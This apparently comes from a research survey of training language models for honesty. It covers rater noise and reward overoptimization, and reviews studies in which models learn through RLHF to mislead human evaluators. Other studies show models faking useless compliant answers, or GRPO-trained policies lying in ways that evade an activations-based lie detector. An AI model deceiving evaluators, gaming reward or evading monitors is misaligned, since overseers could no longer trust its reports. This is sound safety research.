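*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this second kind of claim with AI systems in a game. Members of the public questioned two language model agents about a fictional incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. One agent had instructions to answer truthfully and the other had permission to deceive. Players could ask each agent up to four questions and then had to name the deceiver. They were right in 56.6% of 415 completed sessions, compared with the 50% expected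 from guessing.

The deceptive agent's answers tended to be shorter, more hedged and less helpful, and a simple rule based on such cues identified it 75.6% of the time. A cost model might therefore detect deception better than people do by learning the same cues. But the cues come from one prompt in one game, and an honest answer to a hard question may also be short and hedged. A policy trained against such a cost model could avoid penalties by telling long, confident lies.

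*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares human and AI deception in Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority deceives the other players. Another language model tried to identify the deceivers from transcripts of games played by people and games played by language models. It did better than chance on both but worse on the AI games, and the paper concludes that language models deceive better than people do. The AI transcripts were also longer, which may have lowered the detector's accuracy, although its accuracy rose when it received more of each game.

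### Training can make errors harder to see

The liars in these studies could not learn from the judges' mistakes, whereas a policy in training can. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how human evaluators are affected when a model learns from a reward based on human judgment. Its models had 7 billion parameters and are now far behind the best systems, but the experiment's design is still useful.

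In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to assess it. They could run the program and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues got the correct answers for the first task from readers who had no time limit, and checked the programs in the second with a much larger set of tests.

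The question-answering model was trained with two different rewards. The general one came from users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The task-specific one imitated human judgments of arguments about passages like those in the question-answering task. In the programming task, a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the quick checks that evaluators wrote. The table shows evaluators' errors before and after the model's training. Its last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

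| Task and reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators also got worse.

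The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and wrong answers from these models misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

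The experiment measures whether people recognize wrong answers, not whether the models believed something else. A model could learn to argue persuasively for whatever answer it picks without contradicting a belief. This distinction hardly matters for a cost model in one respect, since the people who would label such answers can no longer tell good ones from bad. The three-minute limit matters more, because raters with more time would presumably do better.

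Later work has not always found the same effect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines faked answers to harmful requests, which look compliant but are deliberately useless. It compares public checkpoints from two model families after ordinary fine-tuning and after preference training with DPO. The checkpoints from ordinary fine-tuning faked slightly more answers, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). With only six checkpoints, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. DPO also gives a model less opportunity than reinforcement learning does to discover what fools its graders.

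### Deception depends on belief

Suppose an assistant tells a pregnant user that a drug is safe when it isn't. A pharmacist can label the answer harmful without knowing anything about the assistant. Whether the answer is also dishonest depends on what the assistant believed, which the text doesn't show. A rater will probably mark it dishonest because it is false, and the cost model will then learn to score accuracy.

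Ren and colleagues deal with this by eliciting the model's belief separately. Their procedure also limits what a grader has to judge. A language model extracts the value each answer asserts, such as a poverty rate of 11.4%, and ordinary code compares the value given under pressure with the value given in neutral conditions. The researchers had found that asking the grader directly whether the two answers matched was unreliable. The procedure doesn't count evasive answers as lies.

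Hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automated procedure's labels 86.4% of the time. In a second check, GPT-4o answered under pressure and was then told to step out of its role and report whether it had lied. Its reports matched the procedure's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This check is weaker because it relies on the honesty of the model being tested.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such labels reliably identify deception in single cases. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK counts this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model took the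 prompt for a writing exercise. Gemini also often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written such a prompt, but rarely guessed this about real-world prompts.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, but it did not when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim would be a sincere error. Any procedure that measures a belief in one conversation and a statement in another would classify the claim as a lie. Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and excluded prompts that offer new evidence for a false claim.

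In another test, the prompt states that a correct answer will help the user build a biological weapon, and requests a single letter as the answer. The test counts a wrong letter as deception if the model knows the right one. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, but then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Its answer was false, but it had hardly tried to deceive anyone. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports label noise in the same family of prompts, and gives evidence that models trained to lie in experiments may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

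Some of these objections don't apply to a training rule for honesty. Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system deliberately creates a false belief to achieve a goal, so they have to separate it from reflexes such as a learned habit of flattery. An honesty constraint doesn't need that distinction because it should rule out both, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that developers can measure flattery from behavior alone. But applying the constraint still requires distinguishing a lie from a mistake, and often from fiction.

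### What agreement between raters measures

Researchers usually report label quality as agreement between raters. The main figures for safety and honesty include one from *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for models that process audio, and one from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025).

| Source | Question | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
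|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Is the answer safe? | Crowdworkers with one another | 66.53% |
| *SARSteer* | Is the answer safe? | A language model with people | 90.8% |
| Ren and colleagues | Does the statement contradict the belief? | An automated procedure with manual labels | 86.4% |
| Cundy and Gleave | Does the answer contradict the context? | GPT-4o with the authors | 91% |

Cundy and Gleave's figure comes from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples they built to study training with a lie detector. Each prompt contains the relevant facts. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave define deception as a response that the preceding context directly contradicts, so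 a grader only has to compare the response with that context. The grader mostly doesn't have to work out what the model believes, because the relevant fact is in the model's prompt.

A clear definition and visible evidence probably explain much of the gap between 91% agreement on deception and 66.53% on harm, so these figures don't show that deception is easier to judge. Cundy and Gleave compared a language model's judgments with their own on 100 samples, using a definition they had chosen, and later found that three of the nine disagreements were their own mistakes. Dai and colleagues compared paid crowdworkers with one another on 14 broad categories of harm. They saw a smaller effect of the same kind: crowdworkers agreed only 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference instead of separate ones for helpfulness and safety. DolusChat's narrow definition leaves out flattery about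 an essay and any lie about facts that are not in the prompt.

Agreement can be converted into accuracy under strong assumptions. If two raters are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 66.53% then implies that each judge is right about 79% of the time. Two judges with the 54% accuracy found in the lie detection studies would agree 50.3% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

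The calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. If they all trust a confident tone, for example, they will agree that a confident lie is honest. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the errors are false alarms or misses. In the *SARSteer* check, the language model and the human raters disagreed on 46 of 500 answers. Forty-three were false alarms, all on answers that refused the request and then gave harmless information on the same topic. The other three were misses, out of 186 unsafe answers. False alarms are better than misses for a strict constraint, but an honesty grader with the same agreement rate could have 43 misses and 3 false alarms.

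### Errors at a uniform rate

Label errors, like a cost model's own errors, can be random or systematic. In the simplest case they are random. Let p be the probability that an answer is dishonest, and suppose that a label flips with probability e whatever the answer looks like. Raters mark the answer as dishonest either because it is and the label stayed as it was, or because it isn't and the label flipped:

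observed probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive, so an answer with a higher p also has a higher observed probability. For example, with an error rate of 20%, an answer A that is dishonest with probability 0.9 has an observed probability of 0.74, and an answer B that is dishonest with probability 0.3 has an observed probability of 0.38. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.36, but A still ranks as more dishonest, and a cost model will learn this order with enough labels.

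An error rate of e multiplies the gap by (1 − 2e), so detecting it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is about 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20%, and 156 times as many at 46%, the average error rate in Bond and DePaulo's data. Using several raters per answer also helps if their errors are independent, but the majority of 101 raters who are each 54% accurate would still be wrong 21% of the time.

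A constraint also needs a threshold, and noise moves the scores relative to it. Human judges miss lies more often than they doubt truths, so the formula needs a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f:

observed probability = f + (1 − m − f)p

The order stays correct as long as the two error rates, m and f, add up to less than 1. With Bond and DePaulo's averages, judges would mark a statement that is certainly a lie as dishonest 48% of the time, and one that is certainly truthful 39% of the time. Dai and colleagues use a scale where a cost of zero means a probability of 50%. Because both rates are below 50%, a cost model trained only on such labels would give both statements negative costs, −0.1 for the lie and −0.5 for the truth. It would rank them correctly but, at a threshold of zero, accept both as honest. Developers could fix this by lowering the threshold if they knew the two error rates.

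### Errors that depend on the answer

Suppose raters trust confident answers and distrust hedged ones. The figures below are invented, but the 70% miss rate for confident lies is close to what Wen and colleagues measured for wrong answers after training with the general reward.

| Kind of answer | Share that raters mark as dishonest |
|---|---|
| Confident lie | 30% |
| Hedged lie | 80% |
| Confident truth | 10% |
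| Hedged truth | 40% |

If the four kinds are equally common, the labels are right 65% of the time. Accuracy would be the same if raters made errors at a uniform rate of 35%, but they would then mark every kind of lie as dishonest 65% of the time and every kind of truth 35% of the time. Here, raters mark hedged truths as dishonest more often than confident lies.

More data makes this worse. With 100 labels for each kind, the confident lie gets the lower observed rate about 92% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does. Adding raters doesn't help either. If each of eleven raters independently has a 30% chance of flagging a given confident lie, a majority will flag it only 8% of the time.

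Because of this mistake, strict priority with a threshold of 35% accepts confident lies along with confident truths and rejects all hedged answers. Half of the accepted answers are lies, and an honest admission of doubt fails however helpful it is. A weighted sum of honesty and helpfulness would at least have let a hedged answer pass if it was useful enough to make up for its poor honesty score.

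Agreement with the user can also distort labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves conditions under which biased labels produce a reward that favors agreement over correctness. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), optimization at first makes agreement more common if the original policy's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. The same paper adds that changes in a rater's own state can bias a reward model. Tiredness may add only harmless random error to the labels, but it can cause bias if it makes long or difficult answers look worse.

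Some of this can be corrected. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison from features of the text, alternating between updating this estimate and updating the policy. On data with this kind of noise, its method predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary DPO. The correction depends on choosing the right features and on assumptions about how labels flip. Without such assumptions, a 30% rate of "dishonest" labels could mean that 30% of the answers are lies and raters catch them all, or that all the answers are lies and raters catch 30%. Developers can distinguish these cases with a sample of trustworthy labels, but getting such labels for honesty again requires finding out what the model believed.

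## How much optimization a learned score can bear

Even with perfect labels, a cost model would make errors, because it learns from a limited set of answers and has to extrapolate to all the others. Optimization then favors answers that the model scores as more honest than they are. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers need to know how far they can optimize a learned score before the quality it is meant to measure declines. To find out, they need true scores for a huge number of answers, which would cost too much to get from human raters.

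### The gold-score experiment

Gao and colleagues got around this by treating the score from one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used this *gold score* to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a policy against each of these *proxies*, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, while tracking the gold score.

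The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 drafts was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic (the best of 30,000 drafts had a good gold score again), so the pattern is clear only in averages.

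Two formulas describe the average gold score, measured from its starting value. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Roughly, a is the initial benefit of optimization and b is the rate at which errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. They found the reinforcement learning formula by trial and error, and it probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

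Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), at a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), at a height of b · e^(a/b − 1).

Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 drafts. The gain falls back to zero at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million drafts. Over-optimizing with best-of-n is therefore fairly hard, since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can go far past the peak. The reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to b. If a is 1, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a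 divergence of 20 to 41, but raises the peak gain only from 1.8 to 2.2.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies tolerated more optimization. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. A proxy's validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655.

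Policy size mattered less than one might expect. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score. The larger one gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a more capable policy doesn't automatically exploit a proxy faster. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and current models are far more capable than either. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

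A KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve. The penalty also allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance, but this did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is useful if one knows where the gold score peaks, but outside such experiments there is no gold score to measure.

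Collecting fresh labels during training should help more. If k rounds of labeling and retraining each cover an equal part of the distance d, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gain of b × d × log k. With a at 1 and b at 0.4, three rounds would roughly double the gain at the distance where it originally peaked. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and assumed that a and b stay the same in every round. The result is consistent with the success of Safe RLHF, where Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model twice.

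### Why random noise cannot explain the fall

The mildest form of Goodhart's law, called *regressional*, comes from independent random noise in the score. With the normally distributed noise discussed earlier, the share of any rise in the score that is real equals the variance of the true value divided by the total variance. More noise shrinks this share but cannot make it negative, so a falling gold score must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better from data in which none were excessively long.

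Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper bound, errors are independent of it, and extreme errors are rare enough (light tails). If extreme errors are more common (heavy tails), some policies achieve an enormous proxy score by occasionally producing a wildly overrated answer, with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement.

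Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. They therefore suspect that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from errors that depend on the true value. In an example of such errors, adapted from theirs, true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, but answers closer to the mean get a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

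| Lowest score accepted | Average true quality of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 0 |
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

The errors average zero at every level of quality, but strict selection still lowers the quality of the chosen answers, because mediocre answers with errors in their favor displace good ones. An honesty score might behave like this if it were accurate on blatant lies and plain truths but unreliable on half-truths.

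A weak KL penalty makes such errors more dangerous. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution for the best policy under a penalty of weight λ. That policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, an answer that the proxy overrates by one point has its probability wrongly multiplied by 2.7 if λ is 1, by 148 if λ is 0.2 and by about 22,000 if λ is 0.1. The paper also computes the highest reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms stayed far below it.

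### How much comparison data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model:

- Every possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p.
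- The training data are M comparisons, each of which shows which of two answers has the higher true reward. The choice of pairs does not depend on the rewards or on the prompt.
- The original policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the original may be at most K.

However the trained policy uses the data, its average gain in true reward is at most

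σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof uses a standard inequality about averages under two distributions to show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt on average. The data give no information about the remaining answers, so their expected reward is μ. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards, and the expected maximum of N such rewards is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an answer the data give no information about.

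Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling only slightly. If pM is 100,000 and K is not the limiting factor, the ceiling is about 4.9σ. With ten times as much data, pM is 1,000,000 and the ceiling is about 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

The ceiling is nearly attainable. A dataset that compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers allows a gain close to σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are large. The square root inside the logarithm halves the logarithm, so this gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of about √2 at most.

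Noisy labels do not change the ceiling. With noisy labels, the chance that a label favors the worse answer is close to one half when the two rewards are nearly equal and shrinks as the gap widens. Each answer in the group is compared many times, so its share of wins averages out the noise, and the attainable gain has the same form with a smaller constant. This result covers only random mistakes, not a systematic preference for confident lies.

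The theorem bounds how much reward a policy can gain from optimizing the proxy, but it doesn't imply that further optimization will reduce the reward. In the proof, the proxy is the expected reward given the comparisons, so a policy optimized against it earns, on average, exactly what the proxy predicts. Within this model, overoptimization can occur only if the proxy predicts more reward than the data support.

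### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 drafts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached across values of n.

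A curve of the form (constant + constant × √log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. The results also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers.

The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well (99.0% compared with 99.2% for best-of-n without noise), and slightly better with noisy labels. Each fit uses only ten trained proxies. The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so it doesn't show whether more comparisons per prompt would help as much. It also didn't retrain any policy, so it leaves out the changes in behavior that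 reinforcement learning can cause.

### Accuracy as a guide to robustness

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that choosing the cost model with fewer errors on a test set can select the worse training signal. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned to judge stories from Reddit votes. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts. Some reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and others answered immediately. The policies then trained on the judges' verdicts about pairs of new stories the policies had written.

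The reasoning judges were more accurate than the immediate judges on the test set at every size. But the policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. One policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to 803 points on the gold model's Elo scale and then fell to 501. Its counterpart trained with an immediate judge peaked at 961.

The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so this doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The gold model answered immediately, which may have favored judges that do the same, and a smaller follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. But the finding weakens the case for choosing a cost model by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, because the policy soon writes different ones.

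### Direct preference methods

DPO and similar methods, including Self-Priority Alignment, train without a separate reward model, so the policy might have no score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones.

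For all three methods, performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose KL limits, the best results often came after only 25% of one pass over the data. The decline was smaller for IPO and for the largest model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, although a parabola in d fitted them about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to sparse data, which cover a tiny fraction of possible answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. A policy that chooses the first two equally often has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that almost always chooses the third, which nobody has judged. If the preferences are about honesty, the third answer could be a kind of deception that never appeared in the comparisons.

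### How good a score would have to be

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy would raise the proxy score but lower the true reward. The paper proves that if all policies are possible, including those that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give all policies the same value.

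A policy's value is an average over everything it does, so any mistake in the relative weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose lies and misleading omissions are equally bad, but a cost model counts an omission as half a lie. One policy lies on 3% of prompts and never omits anything, and another never lies but misleads by omission on 5%. The second policy is more dishonest, but its average cost is lower (2.5 compared with 3, per 100 prompts), even though the cost model correctly penalizes both lies and omissions.

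Considering only policies that the proxy rates highly doesn't remove the problem, but a finite set of policies does allow useful unhackable proxies. For example, if a robot must choose which of three equally important rooms to clean, a reward for cleaning two of them never ranks a worse choice above a better one, though a reward for cleaning only one can.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never reach either of them. The theorem therefore rules out a blanket guarantee, but it doesn't show that a hackable proxy is likely to be hacked. They mention constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative, but a learned constraint is itself a proxy.

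### From a reward to an honesty threshold

None of these experiments measured honesty, and in most of them the policy maximized the imperfect score. Under an honesty constraint, the policy maximizes helpfulness and only has to keep the cost below a threshold. In the earlier notation, where the cost C is true dishonesty H plus an error e, the averages satisfy

average H = average C − average e

Suppose training holds the average cost at the threshold of 0 while the average error drifts from 0 to −1.5. Average dishonesty then rises from 0 to 1.5, but the measured cost never moves. The policy looks compliant throughout. Whether this would happen depends on steps with different kinds of support:

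| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Optimizing a learned score can reduce the quality it stands for | Measured for reward models |
| An honesty cost model has similar errors | Inference from its similar training |
| Pursuing reward under a threshold exploits those errors | Inference, and only where missed dishonest answers earn more reward |
| Dishonesty rises while the measured cost complies | Arithmetic, if the other steps hold |

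A threshold probably reduces one source of pressure, since the policy gains nothing by further lowering a cost that already meets the threshold. But optimizing for helpfulness can still move the policy away from the answers the cost model was trained on. A developer therefore can't use the fitted values of a and b to predict when an honesty constraint will fail.

The data law applies only loosely to honesty. If σ is the standard deviation of true dishonesty among the original policy's answers, M honesty comparisons can lower average dishonesty by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This bound assumes that dishonesty is normally distributed, which is doubtful where answers are either plainly honest or plainly dishonest. The bound may also rarely matter, since a reduction of 4.9σ would satisfy most thresholds. The limit on useful KL divergence seems more relevant, because a policy can reach it while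 pursuing helpfulness.

Work on control tasks such as robot navigation gives more direct evidence about thresholds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out that a cost model can rank every case correctly, put each on the right side of the threshold and still get the average wrong. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 0 and one has a cost of 20, with a limit of 1 on the average. The true average is 2, which violates the limit. A cost model with its threshold at 0 might score the safe runs −1 and the unsafe run +2, so the average would be −0.7 and appear to comply. Li and colleagues argue that models trained on comparisons tend to make this error because they learn the order of costs better than their size. Their criticism includes Safe RLHF's approach.

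To fix this, they train the cost model to score unsafe runs above the threshold by a fixed margin. In the example, a margin that raised the unsafe run's cost from 2 to 10 would bring the average to 0.1 and reveal the violation. They report better safety and higher reward than existing methods on standard control benchmarks. The same change could help an honesty constraint on average cost if a few lies are much worse than the rest, but it needs labels that identify those lies as dishonest.

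## Training with a lie detector in the loop

Cundy and Gleave tested for overoptimization in training for honesty. They let a lie detector influence the labels that a model learned from, then checked whether the trained model told the truth or had learned to lie without setting off the detector.

The Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector (SOLiD) procedure assumes two kinds of labeler. Experts recognize lies and reject them, but are expensive. Cundy says in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that checking one transcript from an AI coding agent in detail could cost thousands of dollars. Cheap labelers don't recognize lies and tend to prefer them, because a model that is free to lie can claim to have solved problems it can't solve. SOLiD uses the detector to choose which answers go to the experts.

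### How the experiment works

Cundy and Gleave used DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. Three commercial language models wrote the data, with instructions to vary the type of lie among fabrication, omission, exaggeration and downplaying.

1. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples, with true labels standing in for expert work. The detector doesn't judge the text directly. It takes the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes an answer, from the middle layer at the last token. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the answer is a lie.
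2. They ran the detector on another 90% of the examples. For each of these pairs, a simulated labeler chose between the truthful and the deceptive answer.
3. They trained a model to imitate the chosen answers. This became the reference model, from which later training started.
4. They trained a policy on the labels, using one of two methods described below.
5. They tested the policy on the remaining 5% of the prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge of honesty.

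The simulated labeler values a lie that the detector misses at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a flagged lie at −1. It doesn't always choose the answer with the higher value. The probability that it chooses the lie is

e^(value of the lie) / (e^(value of the lie) + e^(value of the truth))

which is 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, which doesn't match its formula.)

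These labels come close to giving the detector's verdict strict priority. A flagged lie nearly always loses, and the labeler's taste decides among answers that pass. The experiment also assumes that lies the detector misses earn more reward than the truth, so it can show how this incentive affects training but not how often real labelers create it.

The first training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. A reward model learns from the labels. The policy then generates eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy only on the fixed pairs. The policy doesn't generate its own answers during this training, so it has less opportunity to learn what gets past the detector.

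### What the policies learned

Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already had ordinary safety training. It gave deceptive answers to 22% of the test prompts before further training. The table shows three trained policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely, on 100 prompts each. The third column follows from the labeler's probabilities.

| Method | Detection rate | Pairs in which the labeler prefers the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
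|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

With the better detector, GRPO made the model more honest than it had been at the start. With the worse detector, the model lied almost all the time. The labels still favored the truthful response in most pairs, so the model had evidently learned more than the labeler's average preference.

Across all the GRPO runs, deception exceeded 85% once the detection rate fell below about 70% to 75%, though another passage in the paper puts this threshold at around 60%. Deception by DPO policies changed more gradually and stayed below 25% at detection rates Cundy and Gleave consider realistic. It was also much closer to the share of pairs in which the labeler preferred the lie, so the DPO policies probably learned how often the labeler preferred lies on average, but not which lies would go undetected.

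The GRPO policies' lies almost always evaded the detector that had helped label their training data. The 57% detector would have caught more than half of these lies if they had resembled those in the dataset, but many of the policies' lies were evasive or mixed with partial truths. The trained model lied to nearly everyone, yet a developer monitoring it with this detector would have seen very few of the lies.

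The evasion was incomplete because many of the lies scored just under the detector's threshold but well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

### What a heavier penalty can do

An obvious response is to punish flagged lies more severely. Some idealized arithmetic shows when this would help. Let t be the detection rate and let a flagged lie earn −P, so that P is 1 in the experiment. If a policy's lies are no harder to detect than those in the dataset, an average lie earns

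2(1 − t) − Pt

This is less than the 1 that the truth earns when

t > 1/(2 + P)

Untargeted lying stops increasing expected reward once the detector catches a third of the lies if the penalty P is 1, or a tenth if P is 8. But a policy that tells only lies the detector misses never incurs the penalty.

| Detection rate | Average lie, P = 1 | Average lie, P = 8 | Lie that the detector is sure to miss |
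|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 33% | 1.0 | −1.3 | 2 |
| 57% | 0.3 | −3.7 | 2 |
| 95% | −0.9 | −7.5 | 2 |

If GRPO policies had lied without targeting the detector's blind spots, they should have become honest at a detection rate of about one third, but they became honest only at about twice that rate. Between those two rates, the policies still lied even though honesty earned more reward than an average lie, which is hard to explain unless they had found the kinds of lie that the detector misses. A heavier penalty would have reduced the expected reward for an average lie, but the policies had already stopped telling lies of that kind.

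If the detector catches a share q of a policy's lies, lying earns more expected reward than honesty as long as q is below 1/(2 + P). The policy must evade detection more than two thirds of the time when P is 1, and more than 90% of the time when P is 8. A heavy penalty may therefore deter a policy that is only moderately good at evasion. The deceptive GRPO policies would probably have met the 90% threshold too.

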